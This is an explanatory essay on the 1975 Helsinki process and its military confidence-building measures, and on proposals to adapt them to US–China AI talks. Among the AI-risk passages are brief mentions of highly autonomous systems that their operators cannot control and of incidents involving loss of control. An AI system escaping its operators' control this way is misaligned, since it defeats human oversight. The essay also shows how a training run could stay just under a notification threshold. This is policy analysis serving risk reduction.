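# The Helsinki Process as a Model for US–China Dialogue on AI Risk

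## What was the Helsinki process, and why did both sides sign?

The Helsinki process was a long negotiation in which Cold War rivals who distrusted each other and kept competing still agreed on rules of conduct and on meetings to review them. People who worry about an uncontrolled AI race between the United States and China look back to the 1975 agreement because hostile powers have rarely settled so much without a treaty. Most of them would borrow only part of it.

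The process began as the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE). The United States, Canada and 33 European states took part, and only Albania and Andorra stayed out (Bond, 2025, *The Helsinki Final Act at 50*). The leaders of the participating states signed the Helsinki Final Act on 1 August 1975.

The conference grew out of détente, the deliberate easing of tension between rivals who go on competing. Cook (2023), in *Helsinki Accords Offer Terms for International Cooperation*, lists the agreements that preceded it. West Germany signed treaties with the Soviet Union and Poland in 1970 that accepted the frontiers of 1945. The four powers responsible for Berlin settled the city's status in 1971, and in 1972 Washington and Moscow signed SALT I, their first agreement limiting strategic arms. The conference could hardly have opened without these agreements, since NATO, the Western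 alliance, had made progress on Berlin and on relations between the two German states a condition of attending.

### What each party wanted

The Helsinki process grew out of an old Soviet proposal. In 1954, Soviet foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov proposed a 50-year European security treaty with the United States only as an observer, according to *The Helsinki Process*, Fry's (1993) history of the negotiations. Western governments saw it as an attempt to replace NATO and rejected it. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, revived the proposal at Budapest in March 1969, seven months after its troops had crushed the reform movement in Czechoslovakia. This time Moscow let Washington know that the United States would be a full participant.

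Soviet leaders wanted the West to accept Europe's post-war frontiers and the political order behind them. According to Fry, they also hoped to gain influence in Western Europe through a structure outside the two alliances, and wanted a framework that would contain Eastern Europe's growing contacts with the West. Those contacts had become hard to avoid because the stagnant Soviet economy could not supply the technology its allies were asking for. Poland, one of those allies, cared above all about its western border with Germany. A memorandum from October 1969 records its foreign minister's fear that Moscow, in a hurry for a conference, would settle for a limited agenda that left out borders. The memorandum is included in Bürgisser and Zala's collection of diplomatic documents, *Geneva, Helsinki, and the Making of the CSCE*.

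Western European governments wanted people, information and ideas to move more freely between East and West. They also wanted some military transparency, such as advance notice of large exercises. West Germany, where the border had divided families, judged détente mainly by whether it improved human contacts. The neutral and non-aligned states were not part of the two alliances' separate talks on troop cuts, so they wanted the CSCE to give them a voice on security and to hold follow-up meetings that would preserve it.

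The United States was lukewarm at best about the conference. Richard Nixon agreed to it in May 1972 in exchange for Soviet agreement to talks on troop reductions in Central Europe. Henry Kissinger, who ran Nixon's foreign policy, was ready to trade away a strong American position at the CSCE for Soviet concessions on matters he thought more important. "They can write it in Swahili for all I care", he remarked in 1974 (quoted in Gaens, 2026, *Looking back to the Helsinki Final Act*). A Japanese ambassador watching from London predicted that any result would come from parties "sleeping in the same bed but dreaming different dreams", which describes the Final Act fairly well.

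### From preparatory talks to signature

Finland supplied the venue and much of the early procedure. In May 1969 it sent the governments concerned a memorandum offering Helsinki as a meeting place and stressing that attendance would not imply recognition of any other participant. Most Western states did not yet recognise East Germany. Finland's motives were partly defensive. Gaens describes the initiative as a way to ease Soviet pressure on the country's neutrality and to put off a decision on recognising East Germany.

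Ambassadors began preparatory talks at Dipoli, a student union building outside Helsinki, on 22 November 1972. They spent more than six months negotiating the agenda, the rules, and written mandates for each committee. Much of the outcome was decided at this stage, because the mandates fixed which subjects the conference would have to negotiate. The Western states refused to set an opening date until they had mandates they liked, and the final mandates included phrases on family reunification and the freer spread of information. Foreign ministers adopted the package in Helsinki in July 1973. Negotiators then drafted the text in Geneva from September 1973 to July 1975, and the leaders met in Helsinki to sign it.

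All decisions required consensus, so any of the 35 states could block any sentence. Fry traces this rule to the principle of sovereign equality, which the Romanian and Finnish delegations had pressed for. Fry also notes related rules that the chair rotate and that every working group be open to every state. The talks formally took place outside the alliances, which had effects that Moscow seems not to have foreseen. The British ambassador in Helsinki reported that the Soviet delegation could regularly count on support from only six of the other 34 states, and he enjoyed watching it defend Soviet domestic policy against criticism from Liechtenstein.

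The consensus rule also had drawbacks. Malta held up agreement at Dipoli in 1973 by demanding a role for Arab states, and its persistence eventually won a section on the Mediterranean that few others wanted. Requiring consensus tended to reduce texts to what every government would accept, though delegates thought such commitments would carry more moral force than ones passed by a majority.

The task of finding wording that all 35 states could accept fell largely to the neutral and non-aligned group: Switzerland, Sweden, Austria, Finland, Yugoslavia, Malta and Cyprus. Swiss diplomats had already sorted every proposal at Dipoli into a single document. By June 1974 the Geneva talks were in crisis. Work on the humanitarian texts had stalled, and the Swiss government doubted that the neutrals had anything concrete to offer. Yet in late July the group produced a "package deal" that both sides accepted.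 Bürgisser and Zala record, however, that an earlier Finnish compromise was a formula the Americans and Soviets had privately agreed on, and Western European governments were not satisfied with it. The neutrals were useful partly because they could propose texts that a superpower preferred not to propose itself.

### What they signed

The CSCE's *Final Act* (1975) is not a treaty, and its closing clauses declare it ineligible for registration as one under Article 102 of the United Nations Charter. Participants call its commitments "politically binding". In practice, a government that breaks them faces criticism from the other participants but no legal action in court. A British diplomat in Geneva wrote a parody, the "Ultimate Act", in which the participants solemnly agree that they are not committed to anything. Another closing clause, which turned out to matter a good deal, required each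 state to publish the full text at home and make it known as widely as possible.

The document opens with ten principles for relations between states:

1. sovereign equality
2. no threat or use of force
3. inviolability of frontiers
4. territorial integrity
5. peaceful settlement of disputes
6. non-intervention in internal affairs
7. respect for human rights and fundamental freedoms
8. equal rights and self-determination of peoples
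9. co-operation among states
10. good faith in meeting obligations under international law

All ten principles have equal standing, "each of them being interpreted taking into account the others". According to Fry, the drafters wanted to stop any government from arguing that the sixth principle outranked the seventh. Soviet diplomats still made roughly that argument for the next decade.

The delegates grouped the commitments into what they called baskets. Basket I contains the principles and the military confidence-building measures. Basket II covers trade, industry, science and the environment. The signatories agreed to try to reduce obstacles to trade, to publish more economic statistics, and to improve conditions for foreign business representatives. Basket III covers humanitarian contacts, information, culture and education, including visits between divided families, marriages across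 the East–West line, working conditions for foreign journalists, and the circulation of publications. Its wording is cautious. For example, states promised only to "favourably consider" applications for family visits. The provisions for follow-up meetings are sometimes counted as a fourth basket.

### How linkage made the bargain possible

In outline, the West accepted the existing frontiers as inviolable, and in exchange the Soviet Union accepted language on human rights and human contacts. Neither side would have signed only the half that the other wanted. Negotiators tied the two together through linkage, the practice of making progress on one subject depend on progress on another.

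The Soviet delegation wanted the inviolability of frontiers stated on its own, without qualification. West Germany could not accept that because it would have seemed to rule out reunification, and other members of the European Community worried that a rigid text might obstruct their own political union. In April 1974 all the participants agreed to say that frontiers could change peacefully and by agreement, but they took nearly another year to settle where to put the sentence. It went under the first principle, on sovereignty, rather than the third, on inviolability, after a bilateral understanding between Washington and Moscow that infuriated Italian diplomats.

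The neutrals' package of July 1974 gave each side a safeguard on human contacts. The Soviet Union got a reference to sovereignty and non-intervention governing Basket III, while the West got references to human rights and to the fulfilment of international obligations. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, badly wanted a grand summit to close the conference, and in May 1975 Western European ministers agreed to use the summit's date as leverage on the unresolved points. They had used the opening date at Dipoli in the same way.

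So linkage depended on the Soviet leadership wanting the conference itself more than the West did. Most Western governments could have done without it, and Kissinger would have preferred to. This account calls for some caution because the files supporting it come mostly from Western and neutral foreign ministries, and Poland is the only former Warsaw Pact state among the countries that contributed to Bürgisser and Zala's edition. Western diplomats had an incentive to report that they had outplayed the Russians. The Polish leadership also recorded satisfaction, judging that the socialist countries had kept security ahead of the "third basket" at the summit.

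Cook argues that the Soviet side accepted Basket III partly to avoid the embarrassment of publicly rejecting rights that the Soviet constitution already guaranteed. Soviet leaders also trusted the careful wording to protect their freedom of action. Fry reports the view of John Maresca, an American negotiator, who thought that junior Western diplomats had worn their counterparts down in arguments over adjectives, and that Moscow assumed Western governments would soon forget anything agreed at so low a level. These explanations are compatible, and all of them imply that Soviet leaders expected the human rights language to do them little harm.

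Many Americans expected the same. Émigré groups from Eastern Europe attacked the Final Act as a surrender of the Baltic states, which the Soviet Union had annexed in 1940. The *Wall Street Journal* appealed to President Gerald Ford with the headline "Jerry, Don't Go".

### The review meetings and the dissidents

The Final Act scheduled only one further meeting, at Belgrade in 1977, and any others were to be arranged there. By then the two sides had swapped positions on follow-up. The Eastern states had originally wanted a permanent body, while the West grew keener on follow-up as the Geneva texts improved, presumably because it now had commitments worth checking.

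Citizens in the East were the first to check whether their governments were complying. Newspapers there had printed the Final Act, including a line in the seventh principle confirming "the right of the individual to know and act upon his rights". In 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to document Soviet violations. By the time the authorities arrested Orlov in early 1977, the group had issued 19 reports on subjects including religious freedom, family reunification and national minorities. In Czechoslovakia, some 300 people launched Charter 77 in January 1977, and the police arrested several of its spokesmen, including the playwright Václav Havel. Similar groups appeared in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia, Armenia and Poland.

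These groups had an audience abroad. The US Congress set up its own Helsinki Commission in June 1976, over the objections of the Ford White House, to monitor compliance and publicise violations. Jimmy Carter then made human rights central to American foreign policy. At the Belgrade meeting, from October 1977 to March 1978, the American ambassador Arthur Goldberg named persecuted activists and the governments responsible. His Soviet counterpart called this interference in internal affairs. Many European delegates, who had more to lose if the process collapsed, thought the Americans naive or selfish. The meeting ended with a thin concluding document, and the head of the Swiss delegation judged the meeting 1 per cent success and 99 per cent failure.

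The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the suppression of the Polish trade union Solidarity strained the Madrid meeting, which ran from November 1980 to September 1983. By then other Western delegations had come to accept Goldberg's practice of naming names. The practice was common at the Vienna meeting, which ran from November 1986 to January 1989. The Soviet Union now had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted better relations with the West.

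### How much did Helsinki contribute to the end of communist rule?

Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe within a year of the Vienna meeting, and historians disagree about how much credit the Final Act deserves. Daniel Thomas makes the boldest claim in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001), arguing, according to Cook's summary, that human rights norms did more to end the Cold War than geopolitical or economic factors. Robert Gates, later US defence secretary, conceded that Washington saw no leverage in Helsinki in 1975, but that Helsinki played a major part in the Soviet collapse. Gärtner (2020), in *Europe's Goal Should Be Helsinki*, argues that without Helsinki there would have been no Charter 77.

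By contrast, Jonathan Luxmoore's *The Helsinki Agreement* (1986) found that the accords had disappointed even modest hopes. Cook himself concludes that American pressure over human rights under Carter and in Ronald Reagan's first term did not liberalise Soviet policy and may have made repression worse. Bond, who thinks well of the process overall, calls the review meetings of its first decade unproductive and says this changed when Gorbachev came to power in 1985.

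Luxmoore was writing three years before the regimes fell, so his verdict is good evidence, but only about the first decade. Gärtner's counterfactual seems too strong, since Charter 77 also held the Czechoslovak government to its own laws and to other international obligations, and its members might well have organised around those. The sceptics' best point, that little changed before Gorbachev, does not show that Helsinki was unimportant. Once a Soviet leader wanted Western goodwill, others could judge him against a published standard that the Soviet Union had signed, and people in Prague, Warsaw and Moscow had spent a decade citing it. The most defensible reading is probably that the Final Act gave opponents of the regimes some protection abroad and a tool that became effective when Soviet policy changed for other, largely domestic reasons. Bürgisser and Zala are similarly careful, writing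 that the process "may well have contributed".

### From the CSCE to today's OSCE

The process flourished for a few years after 1989. In Moscow in October 1991, the participants, including the Soviet Union, declared that human rights commitments were a legitimate concern of all and no longer an exclusively internal affair. The conference set up permanent offices and missions, and in the mid-1990s it became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which has its secretariat in Vienna and now has 57 participating states. It monitored elections, trained police in Kosovo and helped broker the accord that ended the first Chechen war in 1996.

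Russian leaders came to resent the OSCE. Vladimir Putin complained that it neglected security and economics in favour of human rights, and that it treated scrutiny as something Western states did to Eastern ones. Bond holds Russia mainly responsible for the OSCE's decline but grants that the complaint had some basis. Britain and Ireland, for instance, kept the organisation out of Northern Ireland.

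Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the consensus rule has left the OSCE open to paralysis by the state that has most flagrantly broken its principles. The OSCE had to evacuate its monitors from Ukraine, and three of their local colleagues remain in Russian custody. Russia has refused inspections of its military activity, and the other states cannot compel it to accept them. The ministers who met in Malta in December 2024 agreed on four senior appointments and the date and place of their next meeting. *Рада міністрів ОБСЄ у Лугано* (2026), published on the Ukrainian site h.ua, reports that the states failed to agree on a budget for five years. They have since agreed on two in a row. They reached agreement on the second, for 2027, on 27 November 2026, according to the OSCE (2026).

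Consensus is also part of the reason all the parties are still in the OSCE. Euronews' *OSCE summit seeks its new presidency amid improbable unanimity* (2026) describes the organisation as a rare forum that includes Russia, Ukraine and Ukraine's Western allies. When ministers met in Lugano on 3 December 2026, however, they still had to agree unanimously on its next chair, and neither the American secretary of state nor the Russian foreign minister attended. Two weeks earlier, Switzerland, the outgoing chair, had tried the neutral states' old method by offering a single package covering the chairs for 2027 to 2029.

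The signatories now disagree even about what the Final Act's language means. The Act recognises the "indivisibility of security in Europe", which Russia has come to read as a limit on its neighbours' right to join NATO, although the first principle expressly protects the right to join alliances. As the Lugano meeting closed on 4 December, six of the 57 states issued a separate statement on indivisible security, pledging not to strengthen their own security at the expense of others, according to Kommersant's *Шесть стран ОБСЕ приняли заявление о неделимой безопасности* (2026).

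## How did the confidence-building measures work, and could AI have their equivalent?

A large military exercise looks much like the start of an invasion. A neighbour that sees troops and tanks moving towards a frontier without warning has to decide quickly whether to mobilise, and if it does, the first state may take that for preparation for war. Advance notice lets the neighbour compare what it sees with what was announced. Movements that match the announced size, place and dates are probably an exercise, and the neighbour can ask questions early if they grow beyond what was announced. Such measures make a state's conduct easier to predict without limiting its forces.

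Kosaka (2026), in *From Confidence-Building Measures to Arms Control and Disarmament in the Helsinki Process*, points to a second purpose. If Moscow had to announce large manoeuvres three weeks ahead, it would find it harder to stage a sudden show of force against one of its own allies.

### From notice to inspection

The CSCE's 1975 Final Act set a modest rule for military manoeuvres. States were to announce any manoeuvre of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead, giving its name and general purpose, the states involved, the type and strength of the forces, the area and the expected dates. States whose territory extended beyond Europe had to announce only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of their European frontiers, which exempted most of the Soviet Union. Hosts could choose whether to invite observers, and no state had a right to inspect. Kosaka calls the notification of large manoeuvres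 the one mandatory measure of 1975, but under the Final Act even this "rests upon a voluntary basis".

In 1978, France proposed a conference on stronger measures that would cover Europe from the Atlantic to the Urals. Western governments wanted detailed rules they could verify, while the Soviet Union and its allies preferred declarations, such as a pledge not to use force. The two sides had disagreed about this since the 1950s. The conference opened in Stockholm in January 1984, when every other East–West arms negotiation had stopped over NATO's deployment of new missiles. According to Kosaka, it survived because the participants all wanted to avoid an accidental war, even though they disagreed sharply over human rights.

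Delegates then spent 18 months arguing about the conference's purpose, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986). Agreement became possible only in late summer 1986, when the Soviet Union showed it would accept on-site inspection, which it had resisted for decades as espionage. The delegates stopped the conference clock on 19 September to stay within their mandate and adopted the Stockholm Document three days later.

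The Vienna Document followed in 1990. The Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023) gives the thresholds now in force, which appear in the last row of the table.

| Agreement | Advance notice | Observers | On-site inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Above 25,000 troops, 21 days ahead | At the host's choice | None |
| Stockholm Document, 1986 | From 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, 42 days ahead | Mandatory invitation from 17,000 troops | Up to three a year, with no right of refusal |
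| Vienna Document, 2011 version | From 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces | Mandatory invitation from 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces | Up to three a year, plus visits to check declared data |

Under the Stockholm inspection rules, a state that doubted another's compliance could name an area and send up to four inspectors. The host had 24 hours to reply and had to let the team into the country within 36 hours of the request. The inspectors then had 48 hours to inspect the area from the ground or the air. The host could dispute the reasons for an inspection, but the dispute could not delay it. The host could also close military installations and other sensitive points, but not to hide an area where a large exercise might take place.

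Under the Stockholm Document, states also agreed not to hold an exercise with more than 40,000 troops unless they had listed it by 15 November of the previous year. For exercises with more than 75,000 troops, they had to give notice a year earlier than that.

The Vienna Document added an annual exchange of data on forces and major weapons, and a procedure for dealing with unusual military activity. A state worried about another's activity can ask it for an explanation. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the worried state can ask for a meeting with the other, and either state can call a meeting of all participating states.

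### How the measures performed

The early record was mixed. In 1981 the Soviet Union held Zapad-81, a very large exercise, while Solidarity was challenging the Polish government, and the Reagan administration later accused Moscow of omitting required details from its announcement. The Stockholm rules started better. In August 1987, the first year the rules applied, American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk. Kosaka argues that Soviet acceptance of inspection in Stockholm opened the way for the much more intrusive inspections in later arms treaties, beginning with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The sequence seems right, but good compliance in those years was partly a result of the thaw under Gorbachev, not only a cause of it.

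Thresholds and exemptions gave governments ways around the rules. Under the Stockholm text, states did not have to give 42 days' notice of exercises held without warning to the troops involved. They had to announce these only when they began, and to invite observers only if they lasted more than 72 hours. Armies also shrank after the Cold War while the thresholds stayed fairly high. In a 2010 article, *A new start for the Vienna Document*, the OSCE acknowledged that the dangerous deployments before the August 2008 war between Russia and Georgia had been too small to require observers. For the 2017 Zapad exercise, Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops, 300 fewer than the number that would have required them to invite observers. States also tended to use up the three inspections allowed each year in the early months, which left none for the rest of the year.

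Governments knew about these gaps. In June 2012 the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly considered a resolution calling for lower thresholds. Russia proposed updating the document several times before 2014, but the United States and its allies showed no interest, mainly because Russia had suspended a separate treaty limiting conventional forces. Later in the decade NATO members were willing to update it, but Russia refused. According to the Arms Control Association, the two sides never wanted to modernise the document at the same time. Bond expects that wary adversaries will one day want military confidence-building measures again, but with fewer loopholes.

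The document still produced some information during the first year of fighting in Ukraine. According to Wikipedia's article *Vienna Document*, by October 2014 27 states had carried out 19 verification actions in Ukraine and 11 states had carried out five in Russia, though inspectors could not enter areas outside Kyiv's control. Many states stopped hosting inspections in 2020, citing the pandemic, but the electronic exchange of data continued.

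Several states tried to use the procedure for unusual activity during the Russian build-ups of April and December 2021, the kind of case its drafters had designed it for. The *Vienna Document* article recounts that Ukraine formally asked Russia on 11 February 2022 to explain its forces near the border. Russia did not reply within the 48 hours allowed, and on 13 February Ukraine requested a meeting. Belarus, where Russian troops had arrived for a joint exercise, said when asked that the exercise was under the threshold. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February.

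Ukraine's request for an explanation could expose a refusal, but it could not change a decision to attack. Confidence-building measures help governments that do not want a war avoid mistaking each other's military movements for preparations to attack. A government that wants a war can ignore the rules or use an exercise as cover, as Kosaka notes Russia did in 2022. There is also less evidence that the measures prevent such mistakes than that they fail against a planned attack, because a false alarm that never happened leaves little trace.

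### Military AI and the Vienna Document

The fullest attempt to apply these measures to AI is *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto 2025), written by an official at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre. It borrows only the confidence-building part of the Helsinki process, without the trade or human rights provisions. The proposal covers only AI built into the weapons that the Vienna Document already lists, such as tanks, armoured vehicles and combat aircraft. It leaves out warships, nuclear command systems and frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time).

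Miotto argues that confidence-building measures are unlikely to succeed if they require a look inside the software. No army wants to tell an adversary where its AI fails, and engineers cannot yet test such software well enough to certify how it will behave. Miotto would focus on the equipment instead. If a country starts flying an AI-guided surveillance drone along a border, its neighbour may care less about how well the navigation software works than about why the drone is there and whether it signals a change of policy.

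The article draws seven voluntary recommendations from this. States would exchange information on budgets, research, doctrine and planned purchases involving military AI, and discuss it at existing seminars for senior officers. They would demonstrate new AI-equipped weapons to one another and discuss the results. The rest deal with accidents. If a drone's navigation failed and it strayed into a rival's airspace, a designated contact could quickly explain that it was a malfunction. Governments would then discuss such incidents and record them in a shared database.

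The measures for accidents look the most useful, since they deal with misunderstandings that notice and hotlines can correct. Demonstrations are weaker because an army can change how a vehicle behaves with a software update, so what foreign officers saw in spring may be a poor guide to the same vehicle in autumn. Miotto accepts that a demonstration would be limited in scope, but sees an advantage in the host not having to reveal the algorithm or the training data. That makes demonstrations easier to agree on, but observers also learn less from them. Miotto does not expect states to amend the Vienna Document soon, and suggests that governments inside and outside the OSCE copy its provisions.

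The OSCE has already developed confidence-building measures for cyber security, another field in which states hide their abilities. Between 2013 and 2016 its members adopted 16 voluntary measures, which include exchanging information on cyber doctrines and strategies and reporting vulnerabilities. They adopted the last of them after Russia annexed Crimea, so a bad political climate did not rule out agreement. Research cited by Miotto found that even unfriendly states may describe their cyber doctrines and how they organise their cyber forces, while only friendly ones are likely to let others watch their exercises. Miotto calls the OSCE's cyber work a success because states adopted the measures, but this is weaker evidence than an example of a measure helping to calm a crisis.

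The OSCE returned to the subject on 7 and 8 May 2026, when Switzerland, then its chair, held a conference on emerging technologies in Geneva. More than 200 people from 50 of the 57 participating states attended. According to the Swiss OSCE Chairpersonship's *Anticipating Technologies* (2026), the panel on AI discussed using it for early warning and conflict analysis, which is different from making AI programmes more transparent to rivals. The conference recommended that the OSCE convene governments for confidence-building on new technologies and develop a coherent approach to them. It proposed no threshold, form of notice or inspection. The OSCE reported that the Swiss foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, said at the opening that the organisation still offered "a space where adversaries can speak". China is not a member, so the OSCE could supply Washington and Beijing with examples but not the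 venue.

An earlier list came from AI developers and academics. In August 2023 Sarah Shoker and colleagues published *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the proceedings of a workshop that OpenAI had organised with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. They proposed six groups of measures:

- crisis hotlines
- sharing information about incidents
- system cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits
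- watermarks and other records of where content came from
- joint exercises, including joint attempts to make a model misbehave
- sharing datasets and evaluations

Companies and governments have since adopted some of the measures on the list. Leading American developers publish system cards with their major models. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that year. Companies can publish system cards and governments can require labels without a rival government's consent. Hotlines and incident sharing between states need a willing counterpart and have moved more slowly, although the idea of a US–China incident line has kept hotlines under discussion.

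### An illustration: advance notice of a training run

The 1975 rule is simple enough to rewrite for AI. What follows is an illustration, not anyone's proposal:

> Each government will notify the other, 21 days or more in advance, of any AI training run on its territory that is expected to use more than 10^27 computing operations. The notice will give the run's designation and general purpose, the developer, the type and number of chips, the site and the expected dates.

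A developer with 200,000 chips, each completing 10^15 useful operations a second, would reach the threshold of 10^27 (a billion billion billion) operations in about 58 days. If it stopped after 52 days, it would have used 9 × 10^26 operations and would not have to give notice, much as an army can declare 12,700 troops and stay below the troop threshold. Developers can also train a model in several stages, so the rule would have to specify which stages to add together.

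The threshold would also become outdated. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a training run just under the limit could produce a model that once needed eight times as much computing. The Vienna Document's thresholds became too high as armies shrank, and an AI threshold could become too high within a few years. A much lower threshold would require notices for many ordinary commercial runs, making the important notices hard to pick out.

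Three weeks' notice of a large training run is feasible, since developers plan these runs well ahead, but it is less clear what false alarm the notice would prevent. Satellites and border guards can see an army on the move, and advance notice of a military exercise explains what they see. A rival can watch a data centre being built but can hardly see a training run begin, so it might first learn of the run from the notice and be alarmed by it. Troops also go home after an exercise, whereas a training run leaves behind a model that its owner can keep using and copying.

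Notice of a deployment may therefore fit the original logic better, at least where a rival would encounter the effects. For example, an AI system that scans foreign computer networks for threats could look like an intruder preparing an attack. But a deployment can't be measured in troops or operations. The threshold for giving notice would have to depend on what the system can do, and the two governments would need to agree on tests whose results they might prefer to keep secret.

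Most of the items in the 1975 notice have a counterpart in AI training. The number and type of chips correspond to the strength of the forces, and the data centre corresponds to the area. The "general purpose" is harder to match. An army can say that it is practising a river crossing, but a developer training a general model may not know everything the model will be able to do, and the same model can write software and find ways to break into it. The details would also come from private companies, which would not want competitors to learn their plans, so each government would first need a domestic rule requiring developers to report. Disclosing the site would help a rival check the notice, but it would also help anyone planning sabotage.

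Verification is the hardest part to carry over to AI. An inspector under the Stockholm Document could count tanks from a helicopter without learning how they worked, and the host could keep its sensitive installations closed. An inspector in a data centre could count chips and measure electricity use, but could not tell by looking whether the chips were training a new model or serving customers of an old one. To find out, the inspector would need records of the computation, which could reveal details of the code and the model, the things the host most wants to protect. The Soviet objection about espionage would therefore have more substance here. Chips that logged their own work could reduce what the inspector has to see, but both governments would have to trust the chips, and American companies design most of the advanced ones.

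The two governments could also begin as the CSCE did, with notices and no right to inspect. In Europe, the first right to inspect came 11 years after the first rule on notice. Each government would check the other's notices against satellite images, power use and its own intelligence. These checks would detect a large undeclared data centre more reliably than an undeclared training run inside a declared one.

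## Who proposes a Helsinki-style approach to US–China AI talks, and what would it contain?

No one appears to have proposed modeling US–China AI talks on the whole Helsinki process, although searches in English could have missed a proposal in Chinese or in an unpublished policy paper. Miotto's proposal to extend the Vienna Document to military AI comes closest, but it borrows only confidence-building measures. Other writers recommend a new détente, or a global agreement limited to the worst AI risks. Both ideas overlap with Helsinki, but neither includes its exchange of security commitments for human rights commitments.

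### A new détente with China

Niall Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, argued for a new détente in a 2024 essay for *Foreign Affairs*. He defends Kissinger's policy against the charge that it was appeasement. In Ferguson's account, Kissinger negotiated with Moscow on arms and trade while resisting Soviet expansion. Kissinger also linked things the Soviets wanted, such as American technology, to things Washington wanted, such as help in leaving Vietnam. Ferguson thinks this lowered the risk of nuclear war and gave a divided United States time to recover.

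He wants Washington to treat China the same way, combining deterrence with negotiations on arms control, trade, technology transfer, climate change, AI and space. He expects the talks to be slow and perhaps inconclusive, but prefers them to 20 years of brinkmanship and a repeat of the Cuban missile crisis over Taiwan. He has no specific plan for AI, though he recalls Kissinger's warning, late in life, that AI could make weapons faster, more accurate and possibly autonomous.

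Ferguson's essay discusses Helsinki only as history. He defends the Final Act against conservatives who called it a surrender, arguing that it committed Soviet leaders to civil rights they had no intention of respecting, and so eventually weakened the legitimacy of their rule in Eastern Europe. He does not suggest asking Beijing to sign anything similar, and says a new détente would not mean expecting China to change. His programme therefore resembles the first two Helsinki baskets without the third.

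His evidence that détente worked is suggestive. He cites the political scientist Harvey Starr, who found that the ratio of cooperative to hostile acts between the superpowers rose markedly under Nixon. He adds that there were fewer armed conflicts involving states from 1969 to 1977 than just before or just after. But other things changed in those years too, notably America's relations with China.

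Frank Sempa bases a reply on that last point in The American Spectator's *Nixon, Not Kissinger, Was the Architect of 'Detente'*. He sees détente as one part of a triangular policy that kept Washington closer to both Moscow and Beijing than they were to each other. Today China and Russia are closer to each other than either is to the United States, and China is a stronger all-round rival than the Soviet Union was. Sempa concludes that Ferguson "may be too sanguine". He also doubted that Joe Biden's officials had the skill for détente, an objection that no longer applies because Biden has left office.

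Ferguson had already conceded that the balance of power favours Beijing more than it ever favoured Moscow. Sempa's argument seriously undermines the hope of containing China through détente. It matters less for AI accidents, because both governments could benefit from a warning about a runaway model regardless of what Russia does.

The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* draws on the same precedent and cites the 1972 Moscow summit, where the superpowers signed SALT I and a treaty limiting missile defences while continuing to compete. Those were binding bilateral agreements about weapons the two governments could count, and they belong to a different part of détente from the CSCE.

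### A global compact on extreme AI risks

Thomas Greminger was Secretary General of the OSCE from 2017 to 2020 and now directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), which trains diplomats and officers. His August 2026 GCSP article, *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, mentions neither Helsinki nor the OSCE, although his background makes him an obvious person to propose a Helsinki-style approach to AI. He instead cites agreements on the ozone layer, infectious disease, climate change and nuclear proliferation as precedents. He argues that no responsible country wants a catastrophe, so a shared perception of threat may be enough to bring even rivals into talks.

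Greminger supports a "light, coordinated framework" of common definitions, minimum safeguards and joint responses. The idea comes from *The Essential Convergence*, a report by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank. The group's president, Sundeep Waslekar, was the principal author. Supporters launched the report in Geneva on 6 July 2026. The ICT4Peace Foundation, which co-hosted the launch, lists the international Red Cross federation and the GCSP among the other co-hosts. According to GCSP's *The essential convergence* (2026), participants discussed the Red Cross, the landmine ban and arms control as models.

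GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) describes the report's reasoning. It identifies four dangers that recur in the policies of very different governments:

- AI-driven attacks on critical infrastructure or nuclear command systems
- help for people trying to make biological or chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation on a very large scale
- highly autonomous systems that their operators cannot predict or control

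The proposed international threshold would cover models trained with at least roughly 10^26 to 10^27 computing operations that also show abilities well beyond the previous best. Experts would review the figure as training methods improve. Developers would test these models for dangerous abilities before release and report serious incidents, such as the theft of a model or a significant loss of control, within about 72 hours. Governments would keep their own rules on everything else.

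The case for feasibility rests on similarities between existing laws and standards. South Korea and China both use a threshold near 10^26 operations, and a bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress would set a comparable one. This is decent evidence that officials have similar worries, but weaker evidence that they would accept duties towards each other, since each government can test models at home without sharing the results. The American commitments are also weak. Donald Trump's executive order of June 2026 asks federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to models before release, and it rejects compulsory licensing. The list of dangers is also more controversial than it looks, because Washington and Beijing would probably disagree about which persuasion counts as manipulation.

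Like Helsinki, the compact favors modest commitments between governments that disagree about almost everything else. But it does not link separate issues, as Helsinki did, and it deliberately leaves out the dispute over chips. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026), Daniel Stauffacher of the ICT4Peace Foundation does propose a package in which poorer countries get access to AI in return for accepting duties on extreme risks, but he bases it on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

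### The official talks, from Geneva to Shenzhen

Private experts met well before officials did. Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run a Track II dialogue (talks between private experts only) on AI and national security. CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) gives that starting date. The participants agreed that humans must control, and answer for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons. They also saw the need for a shared glossary so that each side would know what the other meant. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, they worked discreetly, partly to give the two governments confidence to take up the subject directly.

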